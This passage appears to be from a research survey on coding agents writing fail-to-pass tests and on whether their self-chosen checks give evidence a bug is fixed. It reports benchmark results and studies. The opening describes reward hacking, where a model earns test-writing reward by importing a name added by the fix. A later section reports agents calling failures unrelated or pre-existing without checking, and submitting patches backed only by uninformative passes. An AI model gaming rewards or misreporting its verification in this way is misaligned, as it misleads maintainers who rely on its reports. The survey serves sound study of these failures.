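The exit code matters even more when it serves as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Suppose a test earns 1 point if it exits with a non-zero code on the buggy version and with code 0 on the fixed version. A model that has seen the fix can earn the point by importing a name that the fix added, without understanding the bug. Writing a real assertion is riskier, because a wrong expected value makes the test fail on the fixed version and earn nothing. Training on this reward would therefore favour tests like T6 whenever the fix adds a name that the model knows.

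*Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports a related problem from actual training. Some tests with gaps passed the reward check, so the apparent improvement in the model's test writing did not accurately reflect its performance. One of the two examples is a test for `escapeseq`, a Django template filter.

*ExecCritic* (2026) uses a stricter reward. A test gets zero if it does not "fail cleanly" on the buggy version or does not pass on the reference fix. Otherwise, the reward rises with the test's balanced accuracy on a set of candidate patches, which is the average of the share of correct patches that pass the test and the share of incorrect patches that fail it. If every patch defined `qualifies`, they would all pass a test that only imported the name, and the test's balanced accuracy would be (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the same as random guessing.

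## How often agents write a fail-to-pass test when asked

In several benchmarks, the agent's task is to write a fail-to-pass test. In 2024 the best agents succeeded for about one bug in five. By March 2026 the top score on one of these benchmarks, SWT-Bench, was close to 90%, but agents score lower on newer benchmarks.

### SWT-Bench and its first results

As described earlier, SWT-Bench counts an issue as reproduced if at least one of the agent's tests goes from fail to pass and none fails on the fixed version. Mündler and colleagues ran most of their experiments on SWT-Bench Lite, a subset of 276 issues. These are their main results with GPT-4:

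| Method | Issues reproduced |
|---|---|
| One request, standard patch format | 3.6% |
| One request, more forgiving format | 9.4% |
| LIBRO | 14.1% |
| SWE-agent | 15.9% |
| SWE-agent, told to run its tests | 18.5% |

The first score is low partly because fewer than half of GPT-4's answers were valid patches. LIBRO has the model write five tests, runs them on the buggy code and keeps the one whose error looks most like the bug report. Mündler and colleagues adapted SWE-agent, a coding agent designed for repairs, mainly by changing its instructions.

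Getting a test to fail on the buggy code was easier than getting it to also pass on the fixed code. When told to run its tests, SWE-agent wrote at least one test that failed on the buggy code for 46.4% of the issues, but it wrote one that also passed on the fixed code for only 19.2%.

SWE-agent's success at repairing an issue did not predict its success at reproducing it. Without the instruction to run its tests, it reproduced 44 of the 276 issues and repaired 50, and 7 issues were in both groups. If the two were unrelated, about 8 issues would be in both (44 × 50 / 276).

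### Using the tests to filter repairs

Mündler and colleagues also used SWE-agent's tests to filter its repairs. They kept a repair only if every generated test passed after it was applied, whether or not the test had passed before. Of the repairs they kept, 47.8% were correct, more than twice the share without the filter.

The filter kept only 20% of the correct repairs. If SWE-agent had 50 correct repairs, as in the comparison above, the filter kept about 10 and discarded about 40. A test with a wrong expected value, such as T3, rejects a correct repair, and most of SWE-agent's test suites did not work even on the reference fix.

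As described, the rule would also keep a repair supported only by tests that pass both before and after it. Elsewhere in their paper, Mündler and colleagues describe the filter as requiring a test that failed before the repair, which would make more sense.

### TDD-Bench Verified

Ahmed, Hirzel and colleagues (2024) set the same task on 449 issues in *TDD-Bench Verified*. They started with the 500 SWE-bench issues that human annotators had vetted for OpenAI, then dropped 7 whose environment they could not recreate and 44 whose developer tests either did not go from fail to pass or ran none of the changed lines.

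Their score for each issue is a product:

score = failToPass × adequacy

The first factor is 1 if the tests meet the SWT-Bench criterion and 0 otherwise. Adequacy is the share of the fix's deleted and added lines that the tests execute. For one Django bug, GPT-4o and the developers both wrote fail-to-pass tests, but GPT-4o's had an adequacy of 0.71 and the developers' had 0.96. The developers' tests also checked how the objects were ordered.

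The best method in the 2024 paper, Auto-TDD with GPT-4o, wrote fail-to-pass tests for 23.6% of the issues. Multiplying by adequacy lowered the score only to 22.6. Its tests failed on the buggy version for 392 issues, but passed on the fixed version for only 106 of those. For the other 286, the tests failed on both versions.

### How later methods work

In AssertFlip, described by Filippelli and colleagues, a language model plans and writes a test that passes on the buggy code. The tool then inverts the assertion, and a model reviews the result. For `discount`, the first version could be T3, which asserts `discount(100) == 100`. Inverting it gives `assert discount(100) != 100`, which fails on the buggy version and passes on the fixed one. Because the first version passed, the failure can't come from a missing import or a broken setup. The inverted assertion may still be weak, and this one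 would also pass on a repair that returned 85.

The Otter family of tools, like *Issue2Test*, has a model check whether a test's failure matches the bug report. Ahmed and Shinnar (2026), in *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues*, adapted these tools from Python to Java:

1. A model picks 50 relevant files by name, then the relevant functions in them, and finally reads those functions and discards the ones it does not need.
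2. It chooses a package, imports and a directory for a new test file.
3. It writes one test. The tool called Otter stops here, without running anything.
4. e-Otter runs the test on the buggy code and shows the model the log. If the model decides that the test is not failing for the reported reason, it rewrites the test, for up to ten rounds.
5. e-Otter++ does all this for six versions of the bug report: the original and five rewrites, such as one without code snippets and one that includes a guessed repair. A model then compares the six tests and their logs, and submits one.

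Ahmed and Shinnar tested the tools on 250 issues from open-source Java projects:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Otter | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| e-Otter | 40.0% | 39.6% |
| e-Otter++ | 43.6% | 46.4% |
| At least one of the six tests is fail-to-pass | 54.8% | 54.8% |

The last two rows differ because the model doesn't always choose a fail-to-pass test when there is one. It has to choose using only the logs from the buggy code, since the fix doesn't exist yet. When some but not all of the six tests were fail-to-pass, Claude picked a fail-to-pass test 64% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 74% of the time.

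### Where the scores stood in 2026

By March 2026, Mistral AI's DevstralTestGen led the SWT-Bench leaderboard, reproducing 89.1% of issues. e-Otter++ with Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 52.5%, and AssertFlip with GPT-4o reproduced 38.0%. The leaderboard's older entries match the 2024 results for the Lite subset, so these three scores are probably for Lite too. The two leading entries covered almost the same share of the changed lines, 57.6% and 56.4%, although their reproduction rates differed by nearly 37 points.

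Filippelli and colleagues list lower scores for the two best open-source tools on SWT-Bench Verified, which uses the vetted issues. With the small model GPT-5-mini, the coding agent OpenHands reproduced 62.4% of the issues and AssertFlip reproduced 45.5%. Stronger models may well do better. OpenHands uses SWT-Bench as the software-testing part of its index of language models. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first in the index at launch. Three months later, Michelini and Neubig reported in *The OpenHands Index* that Claude models were far ahead on software testing.

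These issues are old and public, so models may have seen the fixes in training. Repair scores on the vetted issues are already close to 100%, with Claude Opus 5 at 97% in September according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). To avoid fixes that models may have seen, Ahmed and Shinnar also tried e-Otter on 150 issues from a private IBM project, and it wrote fail-to-pass tests for only 4% of them.

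Most of that drop probably isn't due to memorized fixes. New features made up 84% of the IBM issues, and e-Otter had to guess the names of the classes and functions those features would add. When Ahmed and Shinnar supplied names from the finished code, the rate rose to 20%. With those names, the rate was 46% on the 24 IBM issues that were bug fixes. It was 44% on bug fixes in the open-source projects, where e-Otter wasn't given the names.

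### TestEvo-Bench

Wang, Wang and Nie (2026) built the tasks in *TESTEVO-BENCH* from code changes rather than bug reports. They searched the commit histories of Java projects for code changes where developers had also added or edited tests, then ran the old and new tests on the old and new code to confirm that the test and code changes were connected. From 59,950 candidates, they kept 746 tasks for writing new tests and 509 for updating old ones.

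In the first track, the agent works in the new version of the code. It gets a list of the changed methods and the names of the tests it has to write. The prompt requires each test to pass on the new code and to fail, or not compile, on the old code. A test succeeds if it meets both conditions.

In one task from the Java library jCasbin, the old version of the function `hasEval` checked whether an entire string was an `eval(...)` expression. The new version finds such an expression anywhere in the string. An assertion that `hasEval("eval(test)")` is true passes on both versions. The developers' test also includes a longer string ending in `eval(...)`, and that assertion fails on the old code.

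In the second track, the agent gets the new code with tests that no longer compile or pass, and has to update them. An update succeeds if the test passes on the new code. Wang and colleagues say they don't need to check that it fails on the old code because the old test fails there by design, but their selection rule requires the old test to pass on the old code and fail on the new code. An agent could therefore succeed by deleting the assertion that broke, so the scores on this track don't show whether the updated tests can tell the old code from the new.

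| Agent and model | New tests: success | New tests: pass on both | New tests: no usable edit | Updated tests: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.5% | 19.9% | 0.0% | 74.4% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.5% | 19.9% | 0.0% | 74.6% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% | 17.4% | 14.1% | 65.6% |
| SWE-agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.6% | 19.2% | 10.1% | 73.9% |

SWE-agent scored lower on new tests because it more often submitted no test or an edit that could not be applied. Among new tests that passed on the new code, the share that also passed on the old code was similar for every agent, at 20% to 22%. These rates can't be compared with a human rate because, when selecting the tasks, Wang and colleagues removed the developers' tests that passed on both versions.

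Success rates for new tests were lower on more recent code changes, which could mean that models had seen some of the older ones in training. Wang and colleagues also report that Claude Code's success rate for new tests fell from 70.6% to 44.2% when the spending limit per task went from $3 to $1. They calculated the lower figure from the original runs by counting every task that had cost more than $1 as a failure, so an agent that knew its budget might do better.

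Wang and colleagues also measured coverage of the changed methods and mutation score (the share of small faults planted in the new code that the tests detect), but only for tests that passed on the new code. New tests covered 74% to 78% of the lines and detected 55% to 57% of the planted faults. Updated tests covered about 79% of the lines and detected 45% to 46% of the faults.

A test can therefore meet the success criterion and still miss many other faults in the same code. The developers' tests missed about as many, detecting 54% to 55% of the faults on the new-test track. The agents also rank differently by mutation score. SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest success rate on new tests but the highest mutation score, because the tests it failed to produce do not lower that score.

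### What the agent sees and what it may run

An agent that has only the buggy code can run its test and confirm that it fails, but it has to predict what the repaired program will do. That prediction is where most of the GPT-4o tests in TDD-Bench Verified went wrong. In TestEvo-Bench, the agent can run its test on the new code and revise it until it passes, and fewer than 1% of the new tests failed on that code. The usual error was a test that passed on both the old and the new code. The prompt included commands for running the tests on the new code, but no instruction to run them on the old code.

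Showing the model the fix made little difference in the early experiments. Auto-TDD with GPT-4o wrote 109 fail-to-pass tests with the fix in the prompt and 106 without it. When Mündler and colleagues gave GPT-4 a patch and the files it changed for 172 SWT-Bench issues, the success rate rose from 8.1% to 10.5%. The rate was also 10.5% when the patch was incorrect. Telling GPT-4 which test file to edit, without any patch, raised the rate to 15.1%.

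These models could not run anything in those experiments, and GPT-4 often struggled to produce a valid edit. The fixed code may matter much more for current agents because they can run it. The high scores on TestEvo-Bench fit that explanation, but its language, tasks and models also differ from those of the older benchmarks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect.

The evidence that running the test helps is stronger. In Ahmed and Shinnar's experiment, Claude wrote 76 fail-to-pass tests for the 250 issues without running them, 85 with one round of feedback from running them on the buggy code, and 100 with up to ten rounds.

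### Rates per task and per test

One tool can succeed on a higher percentage of tasks than another even though a lower percentage of its tests work. With GPT-5-mini, OpenHands reproduced more issues than AssertFlip, but Filippelli and colleagues found that 39.2% of OpenHands's 464 tests were unsuccessful, compared with 17.1% of AssertFlip's 263. AssertFlip checks more before it submits a test, so it submits fewer and a larger share of them work. OpenHands is the better choice if you want a test for as many bugs as possible, and AssertFlip is better if somebody has to review every test.

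Across both tools and two models, Filippelli and colleagues attributed 258 of the 435 unsuccessful tests to mechanical problems, such as a broken environment or incorrect use of a library. They attributed only 19 to misreading the requirements.

The main TestEvo-Bench scores average the success rates of individual tasks, so a task with one test counts as much as a task with ten. Suppose an agent succeeds on the only test in one task and on three of the nine tests in another. The average of its two success rates, 100% and 33%, is 67%, but it succeeds on only 40% of the tests. For Claude Code, counting every test equally lowers the score for new tests from 77.5% to 70.6% and raises the score for updated tests from 74.4% to 86.1%.

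The benchmarks also score extra tests differently. Submitting T1, T2 and T4 together would earn full credit in SWT-Bench, but only one third under TestEvo-Bench's rule for new tests.

### Tests on request and tests by choice

All of these benchmarks specify what kind of test to write, and TestEvo-Bench also specifies the test file and methods. An agent repairing a bug on its own has to decide whether to write a test at all, which behaviour to check and when to stop. It may settle for the first check that passes, or it may write a better test because it has already reproduced the bug while looking for the cause. SWE-agent's results give little reason to assume that an agent that can repair a bug can also write a good test for it.

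The benchmarks also check the tests against only one correct solution. Ahmed and Shinnar describe a bug in the Java library Jackson, where a method returned null at first and an empty array after an unrelated call. The developers' test requires an empty array both times. e-Otter++ wrote a test that requires both calls to return the same array object. Both are fail-to-pass tests, but the generated one would fail on a correct fix that created a new empty array for each call.

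## How many of an agent's passing checks say anything about the bug

An agent repairing a bug runs checks that it chooses itself, even when nobody asks it for a test. Xu and Wu recorded these checks and replayed them on the buggy version and the reference fix. Of the passing checks they could compare, 46.0% also passed on the buggy version, so those passes gave no evidence that the bug was gone. In 23.8% of the runs where the agent worked undisturbed, it had only passes of this kind when it submitted its patch.

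### What Xu and Wu recorded

Half of the 110 tasks are vetted SWE-bench issues. The other half come from SWE-rebench, a collection of GitHub issues that users filed after the model's training data ended. The agent ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and could read files, edit them and run commands in any order, with a limit of 200 tool calls. It attempted each task six times. Two attempts were baseline runs, in which it worked undisturbed. In the other four, it received messages about its checks as part of a feedback trial. Infrastructure failures ended 17 of the 660 runs, which left 643, including 214 baseline runs.

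Recording began when the agent first edited the program. From then on, software intercepted every shell command and sorted it into one of four types:

- a run of the project's own test runner on its test files
- a script by the agent whose exit code gives a verdict
- a probe, which prints output for the model to read but has no programmed verdict
- any other command, which the study ignored

One of the two researchers labelled 111 commands by hand and agreed with the software on 92.8% of them. The other researcher settled the eight disagreements, and the two of them corrected the software to match. They don't report testing the corrected version on new commands.

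Xu and Wu collected 3,730 checks, about six per run, and replayed each once on every version of the code. A check here is one command, which may run a single assertion or hundreds of tests.

This scheme is weak on probes, because a probe prints output instead of passing or failing, and the paper doesn't define what would make one positive. If every probe that ran without crashing counted as a pass, most probes would pass on every version of the code and raise the share of uninformative checks.

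### The seven roles

Xu and Wu assign each check exactly one of seven roles by applying the rules in this table from top to bottom. "Gold" is their term for the reference fix.

| Role | Pattern of results | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic negative | The agent did not see a pass | 797 |
| Flaky | The agent saw a pass, but the replay on the same candidate disagreed | 15 |
| Not comparable | The pass was stable, but the buggy version or the reference fix gave no usable verdict | 370 |
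| Gold-aligned bug-discriminating | Stable pass; fails on the buggy version, passes on the reference fix | 1,007 |
| Candidate-specific | Stable pass; fails on the buggy version, fails on the reference fix | 370 |
| Regression-only | Stable pass; passes on the buggy version, passes on the reference fix | 1,141 |
| Misleading | Stable pass; passes on the buggy version, fails on the reference fix | 30 |

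Suppose an agent repairs `discount` with the faulty `total >= 99` patch. T2, which expects 90 for an order of 100, is gold-aligned. T5, which expects a discount at 99.5, is candidate-specific, and T1, which tests an order of 50, is regression-only. T3, which expects the buggy output of 100, would be misleading if the patch had left the bug in place. T4, which expects no discount at 99.5, fails here and counts as a diagnostic negative, even though it is the only one of the five that exposes the agent's mistake. The study's 797 diagnostic negatives may therefore include some of its most useful checks.

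The last four rows contain the 2,548 passing checks that Xu and Wu could compare across versions. The 46.0% consists of 1,171 regression-only and misleading checks. Misleading checks are rare, so nearly all of these passed on both the buggy version and the developers' fix. Another 14.5% failed on both. Only the remaining 39.5% failed on the buggy version and passed on the developers' fix.

### Why 46% is not a rate for new tests

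Running the project's existing tests counts as a check, even if the agent wrote no tests itself. Mündler and colleagues found that most existing tests pass both before and after a fix. Xu and Wu don't report the roles separately for existing and new tests, so their paper gives no rate for the tests the agent wrote.

Existing tests probably make up a large part of the checks. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, studied when agents should stop working on a patch. They classified the first passing test command in 893 runs of the model Qwen3.6-27B on vetted SWE-bench issues and checked whether the patch passed the benchmark's hidden tests:

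| What the agent ran | Share of runs | Patches that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| The file or module where the hidden tests belong | 52% | 72% |
| Other tests in the project | 21% | 60% |
| Only a script of its own | 5% | 60% |
| Could not be classified, mostly in SymPy | 22% | 70% |

When an agent ran the most relevant test file, its patch was somewhat more likely to be correct, but 28% of these patches still failed. The hidden tests were not yet in that file, so the agent ran only the old tests and any it had added.

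The 5% figure for scripts underestimates how often agents rely on them, because Yang and colleagues counted only commands that used standard test tools. Reliance on scripts also varies by model. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B issued just 34 recognizable test commands in 230 runs and checked its fixes with its own scripts instead. A model that often reruns the project's tests will have more checks that pass on both the buggy and the fixed code than one that relies on scripts, even if both write equally good tests.

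Rerunning old tests after a repair is good practice, but it raises the share of pass-on-both checks. Suppose an agent changes `discount`, runs the project's old tests, writes and runs T2, and runs the old tests again. Two of its three checks pass on both versions, a worse rate than the study's 46%, even though T2 has detected the bug and the other two checks guard against new damage. If the agent had run T2 and the old tests with one command, that command would have failed on the buggy version, and all of the agent's checking would have counted as discriminating.

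The figure also depends on which checks and runs Xu and Wu included:

- **Checks they could not compare.** They left out the 370 "not comparable" passes. If all of these detected the bug, the uninformative share would fall to 40%. If none did, it would rise to 53%.
- **Runs with messages.** The 3,730 checks come from all 643 runs, and in about two thirds of those the agent received messages urging it to consider whether its checks were sensitive to the reported bug. The share for an undisturbed agent is probably higher than 46%.
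- **Checks before the first edit.** Xu and Wu warn that agents may write good tests before they change the program, in which case the share of uninformative checks over the whole run would be lower. Under their own definitions this can't happen. Before the first edit the candidate is the buggy version, so a stable check that passes on one passes on the other. If the agent writes a failing test first and reruns it after the repair, the second run is in the data.

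### Runs with no evidence about the bug

The figure for whole runs is more worrying. An agent with ten passing regression checks has no evidence for its repair unless it also has at least one good test. Xu and Wu use the term "evidence-inadequate closure" for runs without that evidence, in which the agent submitted a patch, at least one comparable check passed, and every comparable check that passed also passed on the buggy version.

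In 51 of the 214 baseline runs (23.8%), every comparable passing check also passed on the buggy version. In 156 runs (72.9%), at least one passing check failed on the buggy version. In the remaining seven, the agent either submitted nothing or had no comparable passing check. Among baseline runs that ended in a patch, 48.1% had both passing checks that failed on the buggy version and passing checks that also passed on it.

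A patch from one of the 51 runs may still be correct. Judged by the benchmark's own tests, the agent solved 65.9% of the baseline runs, but Xu and Wu don't report a separate rate for the 51. A maintainer who received one of those patches would have no passing check from the agent that could have detected the bug.

The 23.8% could be too high because some of the 51 runs might have had a good test of a new function that crashed on the buggy version and so counted as not comparable, while their other passes were all regression checks. It could also be too low. Xu and Wu accept candidate-specific checks as discriminating, so a run whose best evidence was T5 would be left out of the 51, as would a run in which an unrelated test happened to fail during its single replay on the buggy version. Even without these problems, a sample of 214 runs has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points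 either way, and somewhat more if an agent tends to behave alike in both attempts at a task.

The rate also changed with the model and with the way the agent was set up. Xu and Wu repeated the experiment on 20 of the tasks, and these are the baseline rates:

| Model and setup | Runs with no discriminating evidence |
|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol, free to work in any order | 18.9% |
| gpt-5.6-terra, free to work in any order | 40.5% |
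| gpt-5.6-sol, required to plan, carry out the plan and verify | 8.3% |

The first two rates correspond to 7 and 15 of 37 runs. If the runs were independent, a 95% interval for the difference would be about 1 to 42 percentage points, so gpt-5.6-terra was probably worse on these tasks, but how much worse is very uncertain. The lower rate in the third row suggests that the problem depends partly on how the agent's work is organized. The study tested only two OpenAI models on tasks from Python projects, so it gives no rates for other companies' models or other languages.

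### Evidence quality and successful repairs

Xu and Wu also asked whether patches backed by better evidence were more often correct. They fitted two statistical models to the 643 runs to predict which patches would pass the benchmark's tests. The first used only general information about the tasks, and the second added measures of the agent's evidence. They tested both models on projects left out of the fitting.

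The predictions' AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, and guessing would score 0.5. Adding the evidence measures raised AUROC from 0.521 to 0.694, so the quality of an agent's checks helps predict whether its patch is correct.

The improvement looks smaller by the Brier score, which fell from 0.231 to 0.203. Lower is better for this score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result. Predicting a 66% chance of success for every run would have scored about 0.224, so the first model was slightly worse than a constant guess and the second only moderately better.

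Xu and Wu report this as an association and don't claim that better evidence causes better repairs. An easy bug may be easy both to test and to repair. Part of the association also comes from how they define the roles. An excellent test that fails on the agent's wrong patch counts as a diagnostic negative, but the same test would count as bug-discriminating if the patch were correct. Correct patches therefore get better evidence scores even when the tests are equally good. In the study's feedback trial, improving the evidence produced no detectable change in repair success.

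A pass predicts much less when we know nothing about the check behind it. Xu and Wu start from a finding in *To Run or Not to Run*, where Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents on 200 SWE-bench tasks. When the two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, failed to repair a bug, their patches still passed the agents' own checks in 81% to 100% of cases. For the open-source agent OpenCode with a smaller model, the figure was 11%.

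These percentages describe only failed repairs. To judge how well a pass predicts a correct repair, you also need to know how often repairs succeed after a pass and after a failure. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for ten agents that built software features in successive stages. When an agent's last test in a stage had passed, its code passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour in 52.7% of cases, compared with 45.2% when the last test had failed. Comparing agents on the same stage of the same task gave a similar gap, 52.9% against 47.9%.

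Agents in that study also rarely compared the old and new code themselves. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or existed before its changes. It had checked this by running the test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages.

### Related findings from other studies

Nobody appears to have repeated Xu and Wu's measurement yet. Xu and Wu have published the data on individual checks, so others can recompute the figures, but they share the software for recording and replaying checks only on request.

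Qi and colleagues provide the nearest independent figure, from a study of agents' performance fixes, which are changes meant to make a program faster or use fewer resources. They rebuilt 30 fixes that maintainers had merged and ran each fix's own tests on the code from before the fix. The tests ran on the old code for 28 fixes, and for 17 of those, every test passed. Only 2 of the 30 fixes had tests that failed on the old code for a performance reason.

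That 61% is higher than the 46%, but the two rates are not comparable. A performance fix should leave the program's output unchanged, so ordinary tests of the output should pass on both versions. Only a performance test could detect the improvement, and even that can be too lax. In a fix for the build tool Rsbuild, Copilot added a test that allowed 100 milliseconds for an operation that had taken about 0.04 milliseconds before the fix. Qi and colleagues also chose fixes that changed a test and were practical to rebuild, so the sample doesn't represent agents' fixes in general.

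Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, questions how much a check in the best category shows. The example is a Django bug in a class that passes text to an output stream. Calling the class's `flush()` method should have made the stream send out any text it was holding, but it did nothing. The developers' test writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes more text and asserts that the stream was flushed at some point.

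An agent using Qwen3-Coder made every write flush the stream but left `flush()` itself broken. The test still passed because the writes had flushed the stream. Another agent, using Devstral, fixed `flush()` itself. The test fails on the buggy version and passes on the reference fix and both agents' patches, so Xu and Wu's method would give it the same role in both runs.

When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before the call to `flush()`, the first patch failed and the second passed. The first patch also crashed on output streams without a `flush()` method, which had worked before the patch. Gao doesn't think this single case refutes the method, and we can't tell from it how many of the 1,007 gold-aligned checks would accept a wrong patch.

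## Why agents write tests that the bug can pass

To detect a bug, a test has to do three things:

1. run the faulty code
2. use an input on which the bug changes the program's behaviour
3. state an expected result that the fixed code meets and the buggy code does not

T1 and T4 miss the `discount` bug at the second step. A test can also fail at the first.

Suppose that the shop's software also has a function `checkout(total)`, which calls `discount` and returns the amount to charge. An agent writes T7:

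```python
from unittest.mock import patch
import shop

def test_checkout_of_100():
    with patch("shop.discount", return_value=90):
        assert shop.checkout(100) == 90
```

While this test runs, `patch` replaces `discount` with a mock (a stand-in) that returns 90 for every input. The test has the right input and expected result, but the faulty comparison never runs.

| Mistake | Example | Buggy version | Fixed version |
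|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty code does not run | T7: `checkout(100)` is 90, with `discount` mocked | pass | pass |
| The bug does not affect the input | T4: `discount(99.5)` is 99.5 | pass | pass |
| The expected result is too weak | `discount(100)` is a number | pass | pass |
| The expected result comes from the buggy code | T3: `discount(100)` is 100 | pass | fail |
| The expected result is wrong in some other way | `discount(100)` is 85 | fail | fail |

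A mistake at any step can produce a test that passes on both the buggy and the fixed code, but only a wrong expected result can make a test assert that the buggy behavior is correct.

### Where models fail when they know there is a bug

*VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) scored the choice of input separately from the expected output. The researchers collected 173 faulty solutions that language models had written for 76 competitive-programming problems. Each solution passed between 10% and 90% of its problem's official tests. Twelve models were then given a problem and a faulty solution, told that the solution was faulty, and asked to write one input and its expected output. The researchers ran each input on the faulty solution and on a correct one written by a human programmer.

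On average, 86.4% of the inputs were valid, meaning that they obeyed the rules of the problem. The two solutions gave different outputs on 63.8% of the inputs, and 61.3% of the tests also had the correct expected output. Counting all valid inputs, whether or not they triggered the fault, 78.1% of the tests had the correct output. Subtracting these averages from one another gives the share of tests with each result:

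| Result | Share of tests |
|---|---|
| Detects the bug | 61.3% |
| Input does not trigger the bug, expected output correct (pass on both) | 16.8% |
| Input does not trigger the bug, expected output wrong (fail on both) | 5.8% |
| Input triggers the bug, expected output wrong | 2.5% |
| Invalid input | 13.6% |

At most 2.5% of the tests could have recorded the buggy behavior as correct. Finding an input that triggered the fault was harder than predicting the correct output. Among valid inputs, 26% did not trigger the fault, but only 4% of those that did came with a wrong expected output. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote valid inputs 89.6% of the time but triggered the fault only 31.8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote valid inputs 84.4% of the time and triggered the fault 79.8% of the time.

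In a second experiment, the models had to decide for themselves whether the solution was faulty. They judged correctly in 71.4% of cases and wrote a test that detected the bug in 49.9%. This experiment is closer to an agent checking its own repair, because nobody tells the agent that the repair is wrong.

The benchmark provides little evidence about whether agents' tests reach the faulty code, because each solution is a short program. In a repository, an agent has to find the right function first. In the Vuls example from SWE-Cycle, the agent tested a function in a different file from the bug. Competitive-programming problems also define the correct output for every valid input, which bug reports often don't.

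### Expected values copied from the code

An agent that reads `total > 100` can work out that `discount(100)` returns 100 and write that value into a test, producing T3. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) used a controlled experiment to measure the effect of showing models faulty code.

Five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote ten solutions to each task in three sets of Python exercises. For each task, Konstantinou and colleagues kept at most one wrong solution, the one that failed the fewest reference tests. The models then wrote tests from the task description alone, the wrong solution alone, or both. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the wrong solution and passed on the reference solution.

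With only the description, the models detected about 25% of the faults. Adding the wrong solution to the prompt lowered the rate by an average of 13.2 percentage points, and by at least 9.1 points for every model. Then removing the description, leaving the wrong solution, lowered the rate by only another 1.9 points, so the description helped the models little once they had the code.

Several other measurements suggest that the assertions were to blame:

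- **Number of tests.** Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from the descriptions alone, and 7,789 when it saw the code and had to verify its own tests. The smaller set detected more faults.
- **Coverage.** Tests written with and without the code executed about the same share of lines.
- **Inputs.** Tests written from the description often triggered the fewest faults, yet they detected the most. A test that triggers a fault without detecting it has a wrong expected result.

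The models could revise their tests only to fix compilation errors, so they did not have to make the tests pass. Just reading the faulty code made their tests detect fewer bugs.

An earlier controlled study, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), compared the tests that eleven older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, wrote when shown correct or incorrect code. When the prompt contained a task description and correct code, 73.9% of the generated tests passed on the correct code, compared with 47.1% when the prompt contained the same description and incorrect code. Whenever the prompt included a description, at least 96% of GPT-4's wrong tests had a wrong expected value rather than a wrong input.

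Huang and colleagues also gave models code without a description, had them write tests, and ran those tests on the incorrect code. When the models had seen the incorrect code, 34.8% of their tests passed on it, compared with 26.3% when they had seen correct code. Huang and colleagues treat a pass as a sign that the test checks for the faulty behaviour. But a faulty program gives the right output for many inputs, so some of these tests would pass on both the incorrect and the correct code.

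Huang and colleagues found that incorrect code harmed a model's tests less when the model had written the code itself. Replacing correct code with incorrect code lowered the share of correct tests by 8.5 points when the model had written the code, compared with 17.1 points when the code came from elsewhere.

Huang and colleagues' evidence from real projects is weaker. On 41 real bugs, the models detected 13.5% after seeing the fixed code and 7.1% after seeing the buggy code. These rates count a bug as detected only if every test for it is correct. If one correct test is enough, the rates are 35.3% and 31.0%. The team had also started with 993 bugs and dropped all those for which no model wrote a correct test.

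A test can depend on faulty code even if its author never copied a value. *TinyMonOS* (2026), which describes an operating system written by AI, warns that code that writes and reads its own data "agrees with itself even when wrong". Suppose a program swaps the day and month when it saves a date, and swaps them back when it loads it. A test that saves a date and checks that the same date loads will pass, although every other program will misread the date. *TinyMonOS* recommends comparing results with code the agent did not write, such as the Linux kernel. This advice comes from experience on one project, not from an experiment.

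### Mocks that replace the faulty code

A mock hides the bug only if it replaces the faulty code or supplies data that avoids the fault. For example, a test of `checkout` might legitimately mock the payment service to avoid charging a real card, and `discount` would still run.

The evidence on agents' use of mocks is observational. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, searched about 1.25 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those labelled as agents' work added mocks, compared with 26% of the others.

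The difference is smaller within individual repositories. In 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the median share was 36% for agents and 28% for others, which Hora and Robbes classify as a small effect. In 282 repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the medians were 27% and 24%, a negligible effect.

Hora and Robbes counted new names in the test code containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". The count doesn't show what each mock replaced or whether any test missed a bug because of it. Some commits without an agent label may also contain agent-written code. The study gives a reason to look at mocks when reviewing an agent's tests, but it doesn't estimate how many tests pass on both the buggy and the fixed code because of them. Hora and Robbes recommend putting guidance on mocking in the instruction files that agents read, but they did not test whether this helps.

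### Assertions that check too little

Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined the assertions in 86,156 changes to test files, from 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. They used text patterns to sort the added lines into eight categories:

| Strength | What the added lines contain |
|---|---|
| Weak | No assertion |
| Weak | Only checks that something exists |
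| Weak | Only true-or-false checks, with no value compared |
| Weak | Only checks that the program called a mock |
| Weak | Only a comparison with a saved snapshot of earlier output |
| Strong | A comparison with a value |
| Strong | A check for an error, a type or an item in a collection |
| Strong | At least two different kinds of strong check |

By this measure, 80.2% of the changes had weak assertions or none. That figure probably overstates the problem, because an agent may edit a few lines of a test file that already has strong assertions. Among newly created files, which are a fairer sample, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex also wrote 65% of the pull requests, so it strongly affects the overall figure.

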